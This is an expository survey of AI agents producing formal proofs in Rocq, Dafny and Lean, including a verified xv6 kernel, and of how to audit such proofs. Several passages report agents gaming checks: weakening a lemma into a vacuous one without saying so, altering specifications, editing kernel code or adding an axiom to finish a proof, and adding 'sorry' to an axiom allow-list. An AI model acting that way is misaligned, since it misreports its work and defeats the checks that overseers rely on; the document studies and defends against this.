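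This argument fails here because the compiler stage can reduce the number of steps a program takes. Calling a function takes three steps in the source language, one for the call and two for looking up variables, but only two after the rewriting. When the agent ran into this problem, it removed the fuel requirement from the statement and set the amount of fuel to zero instead of reporting the problem. Any program that starts with no fuel runs out immediately, so the new statement was true but useless, and Rocq accepted its proof.

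Paraskevopoulou discovered the change while working on the top-level theorem, and only because the proof of that theorem builds on this statement and needed what the agent had removed. No later proof would have exposed a weakened top-level theorem, so an audit has to look for such changes systematically.

Most of the 50 prompts on the last day were about this obstacle. The agent explained it correctly and produced a counterexample when asked, but could not overcome the problem. The final theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate. Paraskevopoulou believes that counting steps differently in the two languages would make the rest provable.

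### What 96 hours measures

The proof took about 96 hours from start to finish, and the agent was active for roughly 63 of them. On the first day, it worked for more than four hours after a single prompt. Nobody recorded how long Paraskevopoulou spent supervising the agent, because she did it between other tasks. A rough guess is 19 hours, assuming she took ten minutes on average to read the output and write a prompt.

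Comparing 96 hours with several months exaggerates the agent's contribution, because the earlier months included inventing a technique that the agent could then copy. But this second proof was not routine work, since a person had tried to write it by hand and given up.

Better tools would have saved some of the time. The agent could run the Rocq compiler but couldn't see the proof state (the facts and goals at each point in a proof), and it often had trouble with the names of assumptions. Its working memory also filled up 101 times, and after the automatic summary it sometimes had to reread files. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that gives the model the proof state.

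When the task is to translate a complete proof, the original serves as an even closer template. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes moving the CompCert compiler and its proof from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Automatic reconstruction left 471 proof obligations, which agents finished in sessions guided by an expert who contributed no technical proof solutions.

One of the theorems, about floating-point numbers, had lost two assumptions in translation. The agents proved in Lean that it was false by giving a counterexample, which justified restoring the assumptions. A counterexample can expose a theorem that is too strong, as it did here, but the fuel statement had been made too weak, so it has no counterexample.

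### Ten steps from a published algorithm to a proof

CertiCoq's developer, who had never used an agent for a proof before, improvised the supervision. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) set out a fixed procedure and used it with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 37 algorithms, mostly graph algorithms.

| Step | What the agent does | What the person does |
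|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns the published description into pseudocode and lists ambiguities | Reviews the pseudocode and how the agent resolved each ambiguity |
| 2 | Writes the contract, meaning the preconditions and postconditions | Reviews and approves the contract, which is then locked |
| 3–4 | Generates Python and Dafny versions and tests the Python on random inputs | Supervises |
| 5–6 | Writes loop invariants, tests them and plans the lemmas | Changes the approach if it isn't working |
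| 7 | Drafts the proof without running Dafny | Supervises |
| 8–9 | Proves each claim separately, then makes the whole file verify | Changes the approach if it isn't working |
| 10 | Stores the results and a record of the work | Supervises |

The lock covers the contract and every definition it uses, so the agent can't weaken the contract by redefining one of its terms, a trick AxDafny's scripts miss. Scripts also reject changes to the program and any claim that Dafny would accept without proof.

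Testing the invariants in step 6 catches a type of mistake that normal runs miss. For example, the earlier claim that a counter going up by 2 never equals 5 holds in every real run. The tool takes a real state, changes the counter to, say, 3, where the claim is still true, and runs the next step. The counter becomes 5 and the claim fails, so it is too weak to serve as an invariant. The agent can then look for a stronger one before spending time on a proof.

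The largest finished proof is for Hopcroft and Tarjan's triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network stays connected when any two of its points are removed. The proof has 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas, and took 14 days. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm, which other researchers had to correct after its publication. The algorithm relies on intricate bookkeeping during a search of the network, but its contract is stated only in terms of points whose removal splits the network. A person can therefore review the contract without following the 370 lemmas.

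That review is still a weak point because a person has to read the contract the agent wrote, and reading formal text was the least reliable method in the experiments by Prasad and colleagues. The random tests in step 4 help, but they compare the contract with a program based on the same pseudocode, so they would miss a misreading shared by both. The risk is smaller for famous algorithms, whose goals have standard definitions, than for software written for one company, which has no such definitions to compare with.

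### When the person has to change direction

A failed proof can mean that the claim is false, a fact is missing, or the solver has too much information to search through. The agent tends to stick to its current explanation, and Wesselink and colleagues had to step in when that explanation was wrong or the whole strategy had stopped producing results.

Several early proofs stalled for weeks. Adding more facts didn't help, because the solver was already overloaded. Progress resumed once the researchers had built tools that measured which claims took the solver the most work to check. In a later proof, of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, hiding most definitions from the solver and revealing each one only in the lemma that needed it removed all 36 timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93 per cent. Seven other failures remained after every such technique had been tried, and the claims turned out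 to be false.

The one unfinished proof concerns listing the triconnected parts of a network, a problem related to the triconnectivity test but harder. The agent got stuck in a loop while proposing invariants. A discussion then led to the idea of drawing a graph of which claims depended on which, and the agent used it to work upwards from the simplest claims. That went much better, and the proof has reached 16,658 lines.

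Size is a poor predictor of when such help will be necessary. The connected components algorithm took 55 days for 274 lines, while Lengauer–Tarjan took one day for 3,812 lines. These are calendar days, which include long pauses, and some of the slow proofs date from before the tools existed. Of the 37 algorithms, 19 took one day and 13 took 30 days or more.

For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a network, the person only chose the problem and watched. The agent finished in a day, but it could consult a detailed proof that others had written in Isabelle. All the algorithms are also well known and probably appear in the models' training data. The researchers did not compare the procedure with people working alone, so the results show that it works on such algorithms but not how much labour it saves.

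### Acting as project manager

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account from the formal methods company Galois, is less favourable. It doesn't name the model behind Claude Code, which must have been at least a generation older than the ones used for CertiCoq and the Dafny workflow. Its author set out to formalise in Lean a 2009 paper on concurrent programs that he had co-written. He acted as "project manager" and left almost all the Lean code to the agent.

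The agent wrote a plan, and the author had it work through the stages one by one, stating each theorem first and proving it later. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines. Occasionally the agent completed a large task on the first attempt. More often, its work was headed in the right direction but needed another round or two of comments. Fairly often it got stuck and repeated itself, especially after a change to a basic definition that affected many files.

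The rarest mistakes took the most work to fix. Sometimes the agent misinterpreted a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the misinterpretation into the comments, and later relied on them. Finding and undoing such a mistake took a long time and required an expert who understood the whole theory. Because of these cases, the author thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

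The author also trusted the result less than an expert's work. More than half of the code was definitions, and Lean can check a proof about a definition but not whether the definition matches the paper. Newer models would probably get stuck less often, but Lean still can't detect such a mismatch.

### A project that ran without help

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, built a system that asks for human help at only two points. Before starting, it asks the user about anything the requirements leave open, such as the size of an integer. If a proof keeps failing, the agent rechecks the theorem and the code against the requirements and starts a new proof. It asks the user for help only if that fails too.

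In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of a RISC-V processor in under 30 minutes, and nobody had to step in after the start. The code and proofs came to 1,859 lines of Rocq. A tool then translated the verified functions into C++. The finished program passed 265 generated tests and did not crash in 12 hours of fuzzing.

The task suited this approach because the official manual describes each instruction precisely, the instructions are largely independent of one another, and many of the proofs are short. However, the agent chose the properties to prove, and nobody reviewed them during the run. The proofs show that the interpreter has these properties, but not that the properties capture everything in the manual. The tests, which a model also wrote, can only partly check this.

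The same task was unfinished after 30 minutes when the agent used Dafny instead of Rocq. When Rocq rejected a proof, it showed the agent which goal was still open, whereas Dafny's solver often timed out without giving a reason. Each tool was run only once. The Dafny workflow suggests that this difficulty can be overcome, but in that workflow people had spent months developing measuring tools that showed the agent where the solver was having trouble.

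### Which interventions recur, and what they require

| Intervention | Where it was necessary | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to continue | Compiler proof | Nothing about proofs |
| Choosing the next task | Compiler proof, Galois | How the parts of the proof fit together |
| Repairing a small technical error | Compiler proof, Galois | The proof assistant's language |
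| Abandoning a failing approach | Compiler proof, Dafny workflow, Galois | How to tell a hard proof from a hopeless one |
| Supplying a proof idea | Compiler proof, early Dafny proofs | The mathematics of the problem |
| Approving or correcting a statement or definition | All of these | What the program is for, and how to read the formal text |

The first three are the easiest to automate. A script can tell an agent to continue, and access to the proof state removes many of the technical errors. In the Dafny project, the agent gradually came to supply most of the proof ideas as well. But the researchers were also improving their tools and storing successful techniques during that time, so the model accounts for only part of the change.

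Deciding to abandon an approach is harder to delegate, because the agent's own reports make each new attempt sound promising. The person needs enough experience to notice that ten different attempts share one assumption, but doesn't necessarily need to know the solution. Paraskevopoulou only had to point the agent to the template to restart the compiler proof, although the agent later needed corrections, a few proof ideas and two repairs by hand.

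Approving statements and definitions needs the rarest combination of skills, since the person must understand both the program's purpose and the formal language. Agents have not yet proved an adequate substitute for this person. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent drafted a mathematical document for formalisation and then reviewed its own draft as a referee, but it missed many errors that only the human expert found. The draft still saved time, taking $70 of computing and one day of expert review, compared with about five days for a version written by people.

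Paraskevopoulou points out that people learn to judge proofs by writing them, and agents now do most of the writing. A team that relies on agents therefore has to keep some people writing proofs, or it will lose the ability to notice when a theorem has changed.

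## Directing agents through the proof of an operating-system kernel

In the compiler proof, the program did one thing at a time and the agent had a finished proof to imitate. The xv6 kernel is harder in both respects. xv6 is a small teaching operating system inspired by an early version of Unix. MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system* dates it to 2006, and the university later ported it to RISC-V. The kernel has about 6,600 lines of C and assembly that nobody wrote with a proof in mind. It runs on several processor cores at once, an interrupt can stop it at almost any point, the disk controller writes to memory while it runs, and its file system has to survive power cuts. seL4's proof, by contrast, covered a kernel on a single core and left out devices that write to memory.

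Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they directed Claude Code agents to a complete proof of the xv6 kernel in Rocq. They were unusually well prepared, since Kaashoek co-wrote xv6 and both had worked on verified file systems for more than ten years. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's page on the 123 open-source libraries.

### What the theorem covers

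The theorem is about the compiled kernel running on a model of a whole RISC-V computer. Its processor model is the one RISC-V International has adopted, written in the Sail language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, devices and power failures. A power failure can happen between any two steps, even in the middle of an instruction. At every boot the memory contains the kernel's bytes, and at the first boot the disk contains a newly built image. The theorem states that all of the kernel's invariants then hold at every moment, regardless of the order in which cores and devices act and power failures occur.

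It follows that a user's program can't corrupt the kernel, that the file system stays consistent across power cuts, and that the kernel's checks on its own data never fail. A second theorem guarantees that if the user types commands of certain forms, such as `echo hello | cat | grep h`, the screen can show only what those commands should print. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell (the program that reads commands), the second theorem no longer guarantees anything about the output, but the first theorem still holds.

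Neither theorem guarantees that the kernel makes progress. A processor that jumps to the same instruction forever never breaks an invariant, so a kernel that freezes could satisfy the first theorem. The second limits what may appear on the screen but doesn't require anything to appear. The agents had to prove that the kernel acquires its spinlocks (locks that a core waits for in a loop) in a fixed order. This order prevents one kind of deadlock in practice, but it isn't part of the final statement.

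The theorems also don't cover information leaks. For example, one process might learn about another by timing its own disk reads. The kernel may still halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space in its table of files in use.

### The part that people have to read

Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the project's 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and tools generated the rest. Rocq can list every definition that a theorem's statement depends on. For the theorem about screen output, the list is short by comparison:

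| Definitions | Lines |
|---|---|
| Sail model of the processor | 21,212 |
| The rest of the machine, including shared memory | 1,202 |
| Devices | 1,797 |
| Initial disk image | 37 |
| What the screen may show | 1,591 |

The total is close to the 26,000 lines behind the libsignal proofs, but most of it is a processor model that other people also use and check. A user must also trust Rocq's checker, the tool that translates Sail into Rocq, and a script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq.

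The specifications of individual kernel functions run to 85,000 lines but don't appear in the table. The proof of the final theorem uses them, but the theorem's statement doesn't mention them. If two of them are incompatible, Rocq rejects the final proof. This happened with two routines that could both write to the serial port. Each had a valid proof that assumed exclusive control of the port, but the final proof could not satisfy both assumptions. The conflict reflected a real bug, because the two routines together could overfill the port's buffer.

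Rocq cannot detect errors in the machine model, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared the model with an emulator, a RISC-V circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests found 35 discrepancies. Most had no effect on xv6, but one was serious. The model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. Until Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the model and the driver's proof, the theorem covered only disks that process requests in order.

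### Agent time and human time

The first version of the work, from September 2026, reported a proof of the kernel after 77 days. The October revision covers 102 days and adds proofs about the shell and several other user programs. Its figures come from the transcripts that Claude Code keeps of every session.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Agent sessions | 492, plus 2,765 runs by sub-agents |
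| Agent time, all sessions added together | 2,153 hours |
| Time with at least one agent active | 1,272 hours |
| Prompts typed by the authors | 6,058, with 160,091 words |
| Claude subscriptions | under $3,000 |

Claude Code deletes old transcripts by default, and about 9 per cent of the sessions are missing, so the counts are slightly low. Agent time includes time spent waiting for Rocq to check proofs. At least one agent was active for about half of the hours in the 102 days, including nights.

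Nobody measured the authors' own time. Each typed about 30 prompts a day, half of them no longer than 13 words. A typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof", and in the long ones they told the agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. At ten minutes per prompt, the guess used earlier for the compiler proof, they would have spent about 1,000 hours. Two people working full time have about 1,170 hours in 102 days, so they would have done little else. At five minutes per prompt, the total would be about 500 hours. Three to seven person-months therefore seems plausible, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's proof. The two theorems differ, though, and xv6's proof could build on Iris, the Rocq library for concurrent programs, and on the existing Sail model.

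The $3,000 is also a poor guide to what others would pay. It excludes the unreported cost of rented computers and reflects flat-rate subscriptions. The agents read 174 billion tokens (units of text a few characters long), nearly all of them from a cache. Even at an assumed ten cents per million, those tokens would cost $17,400.

### Work the agents did well

Once a function had a clear specification and it was clear which code could use which data, the agents usually completed its proof without much help. They also worked through detail that people would not tolerate. The kernel compiles to about 8,600 instructions, and the kernel-specific part of the proof has about 84 lines per instruction, compared with 33 in the no-crash proof from Anthropic's project.

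Some of the proofs' length is deliberate. People who write Rocq proofs like to save typing with commands that search for a step automatically, but the search is slow. The agents could spell out each step instead, which made the proofs longer but faster to check. One agent examined Rocq's source code for bottlenecks, found several places where the running time grew with the square of the input size, and changed the proofs to avoid them.

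The researchers also used proof attempts that took little effort to improve specifications. When they were unsure about a draft specification, they asked an agent to prove it, expecting the proof to fail. They then used the cases where it failed to find what they had missed in the draft.

### Deciding which code may use which memory

Suppose two cores execute `count++`. Each loads the count, adds 1 and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one increment is lost. A lock prevents this, and *concurrent separation logic*, the method behind Iris, is a way to prove that it does. The method treats permission to use a memory location as something only one owner can have at a time.

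1. While the lock is free, the permission for `count` belongs to the lock.
2. A core that acquires the lock receives the permission. Its proof can now treat `count` as if no other core existed.
3. To release the lock, the core has to give the permission back.

The final theorem covers every order in which the cores might run, even though the proof of the function never mentions the other cores. The rule that the lock owns `count` makes this possible, and somebody has to choose such a rule for every piece of shared data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did much of this themselves, having found that agents were not good at it.

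A kernel's rules are less obvious than the counter's. For example, each process has its own lock, but the field that records its parent belongs to a separate lock, because some operations change the parents of several processes at once. The function that cleans up after a process held only the process's own lock when it cleared that field. Its proof failed because the function lacked permission to change the field, and the mistake turned out to be in the code.

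### Crash safety in the file system

Power cuts provide the clearest example of the authors' contribution. Deleting a file requires at least two changes: removing its name from a directory and lowering its link count, which records how many names the file has. If the power fails between the two, the link count is wrong. xv6 avoids this with a log, a reserved area of the disk.

1. A system call, such as a request to delete a file, changes copies of the disk's blocks in memory.
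2. When no such call is partway through, xv6 writes the changed blocks to the log.
3. It then writes the log's header, which lists those blocks. This step commits the changes.
4. It copies the blocks to their normal places.
5. After a power cut, xv6 reads the header and, if it finds committed changes, copies those blocks again.

A power cut before step 3 cancels the deletion completely, and a later one can't undo it.

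The agents' first specifications described all of this as bytes in disk blocks. The proof of each system call then had to show that if the power failed after the call's changes and recovery ran, the bytes would still form a consistent file system. The agents could not finish these proofs. The specifications were very long, and small changes broke them. Their invariants, such as limits on link counts, were enough to show that the kernel wouldn't crash but didn't connect the bytes to files and directories.

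The researchers required the agents to start from two design decisions. The first was a strict boundary at the log, with two views of the disk. D is the contents that would remain after a power cut and recovery, and M is the latest contents in memory. System calls change only M. A commit makes D equal to M in one step, and recovery leaves D unchanged. Only the log's proof has to deal with power cuts, and it does so once for all system calls. The second decision was to state the invariants in terms of files and directories.

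Two gaps remained. M is inconsistent halfway through a deletion, so the proof must show that a commit can't happen then. Any file that a system call has locked for changes must belong to an unfinished transaction. A commit waits until every transaction has finished, so no file is locked for changes when the commit happens, and every unlocked file satisfies its invariant.

The other gap was the commit, which must not stop halfway. An xv6 block occupies two disk sectors, but the disk guarantees only that it writes a single sector completely or not at all. The header's contents take up only 124 bytes, so they fit into the first sector and are covered by this guarantee. The proof also had to establish that the disk doesn't report a write as finished while the data is still in its cache.

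Link counts needed another approach, because checking one directly would mean searching every directory for names of the file, and a system call locks only a few directories. In the proof, each directory entry holds a token for the file it names, and the file's link count must equal the number of tokens for that file. Deleting a name returns its token, which justifies lowering the count without checking the rest of the disk.

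Finding a workable plan for crash safety took three attempts. The final plan follows the general approach of Perennial, a system for verifying storage software that the two authors had published with colleagues in 2019. A team without that background might have needed more attempts or not recognised what was wrong with the first plan.

### Proofs that kept growing

The failed file-system proof was one of several that grew without getting closer to the goal. An agent asked to prove that running a user's program is safe began stating theorems about every instruction the program might execute and everything its memory might contain. Because a process can move between cores, another agent had to add the current core's number to the specifications, and it started rewriting every specification and proof in the project.

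Each time, Kaashoek and Zeldovich watched for several days before they understood the problem. They then stopped the agent, discarded its work and gave a new agent a more precise goal. They partly blame themselves, because in each case they had not fully understood what they were asking for.

One such proof resumed with less direction from the authors. They had replaced their simple model of shared memory with one in which a core can briefly read an outdated value, as real processors allow. An agent spent about two days trying to adapt the proof for the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. Telling it to step back and reconsider didn't help. The authors then asked a second agent to study the failed designs and a third to review the result. These two agents passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, along with a Rocq outline that contained the definitions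 but assumed the proofs. Each round exposed new problems. The first agent then completed the proof in about two hours.

Changing an existing specification was slower than writing a new one, because many other proofs depended on it. When the authors began proving that `echo hello world` prints the right words, they found that the specifications of several system calls were too weak. They found the weaknesses one at a time, and each took about an hour to correct.

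### An axiom in place of a bug fix

Agents also tried to finish a proof by changing the problem. The function `ialloc` finds an unused inode, the record that describes a file on disk, and reserves it for a new file. The function briefly holds no lock, so the proof had to show that nothing else could change the inode during that time.

An agent that couldn't complete a proof changed the kernel's source code instead. The authors noticed because the agent had no permission to upload the change to the official version. In another attempt, the agent added an axiom. Rocq accepted the proof, but the project's automatic checks listed the axioms that the final theorem depended on, which revealed the new one.

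The claim was unprovable because of a bug in another function, `iput`, which releases inodes. It could fail as follows:

1. Process A deletes a file. `iput` marks the inode as free on disk, but the kernel still counts A as using it.
2. Process B creates a file and receives the same inode. The kernel now counts two users.
3. B deletes its file. The count falls from two to one, so `iput` leaves the inode for the last user to free.
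4. A's call finishes and the count falls to zero. But A has already done its freeing, so nobody frees the inode again.

The inode now belongs to no file, but xv6 can't reuse it until the next restart. The fix marks the inode as free only after lowering the count. The authors were at first unsure this was safe, because no other file-system code worked that way. They added the fix to the official version of xv6 after the agents proved the kernel correct with it.

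### The theorem with a fresh disk

Neither Rocq nor the axiom check detected the most serious mistake. Near the end of the kernel proof, the authors asked an agent to confirm that all the separate projects were complete and to archive their notes. The agent replied that the crash-safety project was incomplete. The crash-safety theorem assumed that the disk returned to its newly built contents at every restart. A file system that scrambled every file in a power cut would therefore satisfy the theorem, which did not cover restarting from the scrambled disk.

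An agent had recorded the problem in the project's notes, using the word "vacuous", but the note was one item in a long list of technical details that the authors had not read in full. By October the notes for the whole project came to 165,505 lines. No later proof depended on the missing part, whereas one had depended on the fuel statement in the compiler proof. A routine question about whether the work was finished revealed the problem.

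### Keeping later agents on course

Three habits reduced such problems. The first was to start new agents often. A long-running agent accumulates assumptions that nobody else can see, so the authors had it write a status report for a new agent, then asked the new agent to explain the state of the work and what it planned to do. This often exposed a wrong assumption. It works less well for assumptions already built into the code, because new agents tend to copy the existing design.

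The second habit was the design review that had rescued the buffer cache. One round of review could find several problems that would otherwise have appeared one by one.

The third was to keep specifications and proofs apart. Early in the project, one file contained a function's specification, its definitions and its proof. Agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined a term until the result guaranteed almost nothing. Each function now has four files: the specification, facts about its machine code, the proof, and a file that connects the proof to those of the functions it calls. An agent writing a proof therefore has no reason to change the specification. The separation also lets several agents work at once and lets Rocq check many proofs in parallel.

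### Thirteen bugs

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in the Sail processor model, one in the tool that translates that model into Lean, and one in the `grep` program. The table lists some of the bugs not yet mentioned.

| Component | Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Processor model | One core could restore a memory mapping that another had just removed | The page-table invariant could not be proved |
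| Directory lookup | Using `..` could crash the kernel after a process's directory and its parent were both deleted | The proof of path lookup got stuck |
| File writing | After a failed write, a file could show new data and later go back to the old | Not every changed block reached the log |
| Startup code | The kernel did not switch on a processor feature that it needed | The proof had to cover errors that the kernel couldn't handle |
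| `kill(0)` | The call marked an unused process slot, so a future process died as soon as it started | The accurate specification looked strange |

The startup bug had gone unnoticed because the developers tested xv6 only on an emulator, which turns the feature on automatically. The last bug broke none of the kernel's invariants, so the first theorem would have been true even with the bug. Specifying the system call exposed it, because the specification had to state what `kill(0)` actually did.

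### Repairing the proof after each change

Because the proof is about one particular binary, even a small edit to the C code can shift addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs. The proof was updated 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the new source code added a check that changed a specification as well as the addresses. The 25 updates with surviving transcripts used 1.8 per cent of the project's agent time.

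Most of these changes were small, so they don't show how much work a major new feature would cause. Changes to the processor model give some indication. The fix for its page-table bug, which arrived with other updates, took 10.9 hours of agent time, while two smaller changes took 1.7 and 0.8 hours.

The authors later asked an agent to move the whole development from Rocq to Lean. They don't report how many hours or prompts this took, but say it needed far less supervision than the original proof. The Lean version has about half as many lines and checks about five times faster. When one author switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed, since their conversations with the agents were about the kernel rather than the proof language. Theorem Labs reports a similar reduction in effort on an easier task: translating 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook took about two person-days, compared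 with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

### How much of the direction future agents might need

The Lean port suggests that an agent needs much less direction once somebody has found the right abstractions. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions, and the xv6 proof fits that description. But some of these tasks are more likely than others to keep requiring people.

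An abstraction used only inside the proof doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The split between D and M is useful because it makes the proof manageable, which an agent could discover by trying it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute the weakness to current agents, and there are signs that it will shrink. They used their most capable models, from Anthropic's Fable line, to lead large changes because these were better at keeping specifications meaningful and finishing the work. Cheaper models were adequate for individual proofs. The buffer-cache reviews also found flaws that the first agent and the authors had missed.

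Choosing the final theorem is different, because Rocq can't check whether it is the one people want. Even so, the fresh-disk episode is weak evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do. An agent had recognised the problem and written it down, but nobody brought it to the authors' attention. Another agent assigned only to look for such admissions might have found it weeks earlier. People will probably keep making the decisions about purpose, such as what `kill(0)` should do or whether a kernel that can freeze is good enough.

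The project's results don't show how large that remainder is. The authors didn't try the task without their own guidance or compare different models on it. They also don't report how many of their 6,058 prompts contained a design decision and how many only named the next function to prove. Repeating the experiment on xv6 would no longer be a fair test, because the finished proof is public and future models may have trained on it. A better test would use an unfamiliar kernel, fix the final theorem in advance, and record each design decision a person had to make.

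## Auditing what has been proved

Once a sound checker has accepted a proof, even one of a million lines, the auditor doesn't have to read it but still has to find out what the theorem means, what it assumes and how much of the running program it covers. Reading the theorem comes first, because the other steps are of little use if it is the wrong theorem.

| Step | Catches | Misses | Who can do it |
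|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the final theorem and every definition behind it | A theorem about the wrong thing | Whatever the reader overlooks | A person; a machine can list the definitions |
| 2. List axioms and unfinished proofs | Gaps, and assumptions declared as axioms | Assumptions written as conditions of the theorem | A machine |
| 3. Recheck with an independent checker | Bugs in the main checker | Bugs that both checkers have | A machine |
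| 4. Test the assumptions and the specification | Impossible assumptions, and specifications that accept wrong results | Faults that no test case touches | A machine, once a person has supplied expected results |
| 5. Compare the formal model with the running program | Differences in behaviour | Rare differences | A machine, if the model can run |
| 6. Test the parts outside the proof | Ordinary bugs in parsers, libraries and runtimes | Inputs that nobody tried | A machine, once a person has worked out which parts these are |

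### Reading the theorem and its definitions

Suppose an agent delivers a Lean version of the array maximum that works on lists. Without its proof, the theorem looks like this:

```
def IsMax (m : Int) (l : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m

theorem largest_correct (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    IsMax (largest l) l
```

The theorem looks right, but `IsMax` doesn't require `m` to be in the list, so the faulty program that returns 0 for −4 and −2 satisfies it too. An auditor has to trace each definition back to ones that others have already checked, such as those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

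In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? These questions correspond to the first three steps of the audit. Steps 5 and 6 have no counterpart because a mathematical theorem has no running program to match.

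Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 prompted the questions. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

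A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a garbled version of a deep theorem would usually be false. That argument is weaker for software, where the typical mistake is to leave out a requirement, which makes the theorem easier to prove.

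Lean's arithmetic can also mislead a reader. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero gives 0. If an agent wrote the condition that a list is not empty as `l.length - 1 ≥ 0`, the empty list would meet it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, built automatic checkers for such mistakes and ran them on about 10,000 problems. The checkers raised 4,833 findings and, for 398 of these, also produced mechanical evidence of a serious defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. The rest are warnings that someone has to judge, and many of the benchmark problems are copies of one another, so the counts are not error rates.

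Language models can help with the reading. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) had one model translate each Lean statement into English without seeing the comments, and another compare the translation with the source. They combined this with a direct comparison, numerical tests and a check for contradictory assumptions. On three sets of labelled statements, 1.9 to 9.2 per cent of the statements that the combined method accepted were wrong, compared with 4.4 to 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 judging alone. The combined method also flagged 15 to 45 per cent of the correct statements, so a person would still have many to read.

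### Listing axioms and unfinished proofs

Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof relies on a lemma whose own proof is unfinished. The command `#print axioms largest_correct` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom that the proof depends on, directly or indirectly (*Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean Language Reference). Three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, are harmless, but `sorryAx` in the list means that some proof is incomplete. Rocq's equivalent command is `Print Assumptions`.

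This list would have exposed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The proof exploits a function that extracts part of a text. If the part starts far beyond the end of the text, the function returns an empty text according to its Lean definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A Lean proof may use the results of compiled code, so the proof could combine the two versions to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from such a contradiction, including the theorem. Lean showed the blue marks, but the list of axioms included an extra one for compiled code.

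The axiom list doesn't include assumptions that appear as conditions of the theorem itself. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), the researchers turned an unproved premise into such a condition, and the project relied on source code scans and mathematical review to catch conditions of this kind. A script also compared the axioms with an expected list. When this check failed during a repair, an agent added `sorry` to the expected list to make it pass. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the project recorded no other such case. An auditor should still keep such scripts where agents can't edit them.

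A tool called comparator automates more of this. The auditor writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, where it can't damage the machine. Comparator then checks that the agent proved that exact statement using only permitted axioms. This check answers Buzzard's question about whether the code proves the theorem as stated, and it would catch an agent that weakened the final theorem, as Claude did with an intermediate one in the CertiCoq proof. The current Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends comparator for both.

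Even compiling a proof can be a problem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, but the proof was wrong.

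De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the kernel's treatment of nested data types.

1. A data type can contain itself inside another type. A tree, for example, may have nodes that each hold a list of trees.
2. To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands for "list of trees".
3. Some types take a parameter that none of their fields use. Such a parameter vanished from the auxiliary type.
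4. The kernel therefore never checked the expression in the parameter's place, and an invalid one could get through. Kumar's proof used this to derive a contradiction.

Lean's usual front end checks these expressions and would have caught the invalid one, but a Lean program can send a declaration straight to the kernel. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a reduced version of the bug on 28 July. Some users suggested restricting programs that bypass the front end, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel must reject invalid input on its own.

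The proof also passed an independent checker, nanoda. Nanoda checked the expression that the kernel skipped, but the version in use had a different bug, which the expression also exploited. Nanoda's maintainer had fixed that bug about a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Additional checkers help only if people write them independently and keep them up to date.

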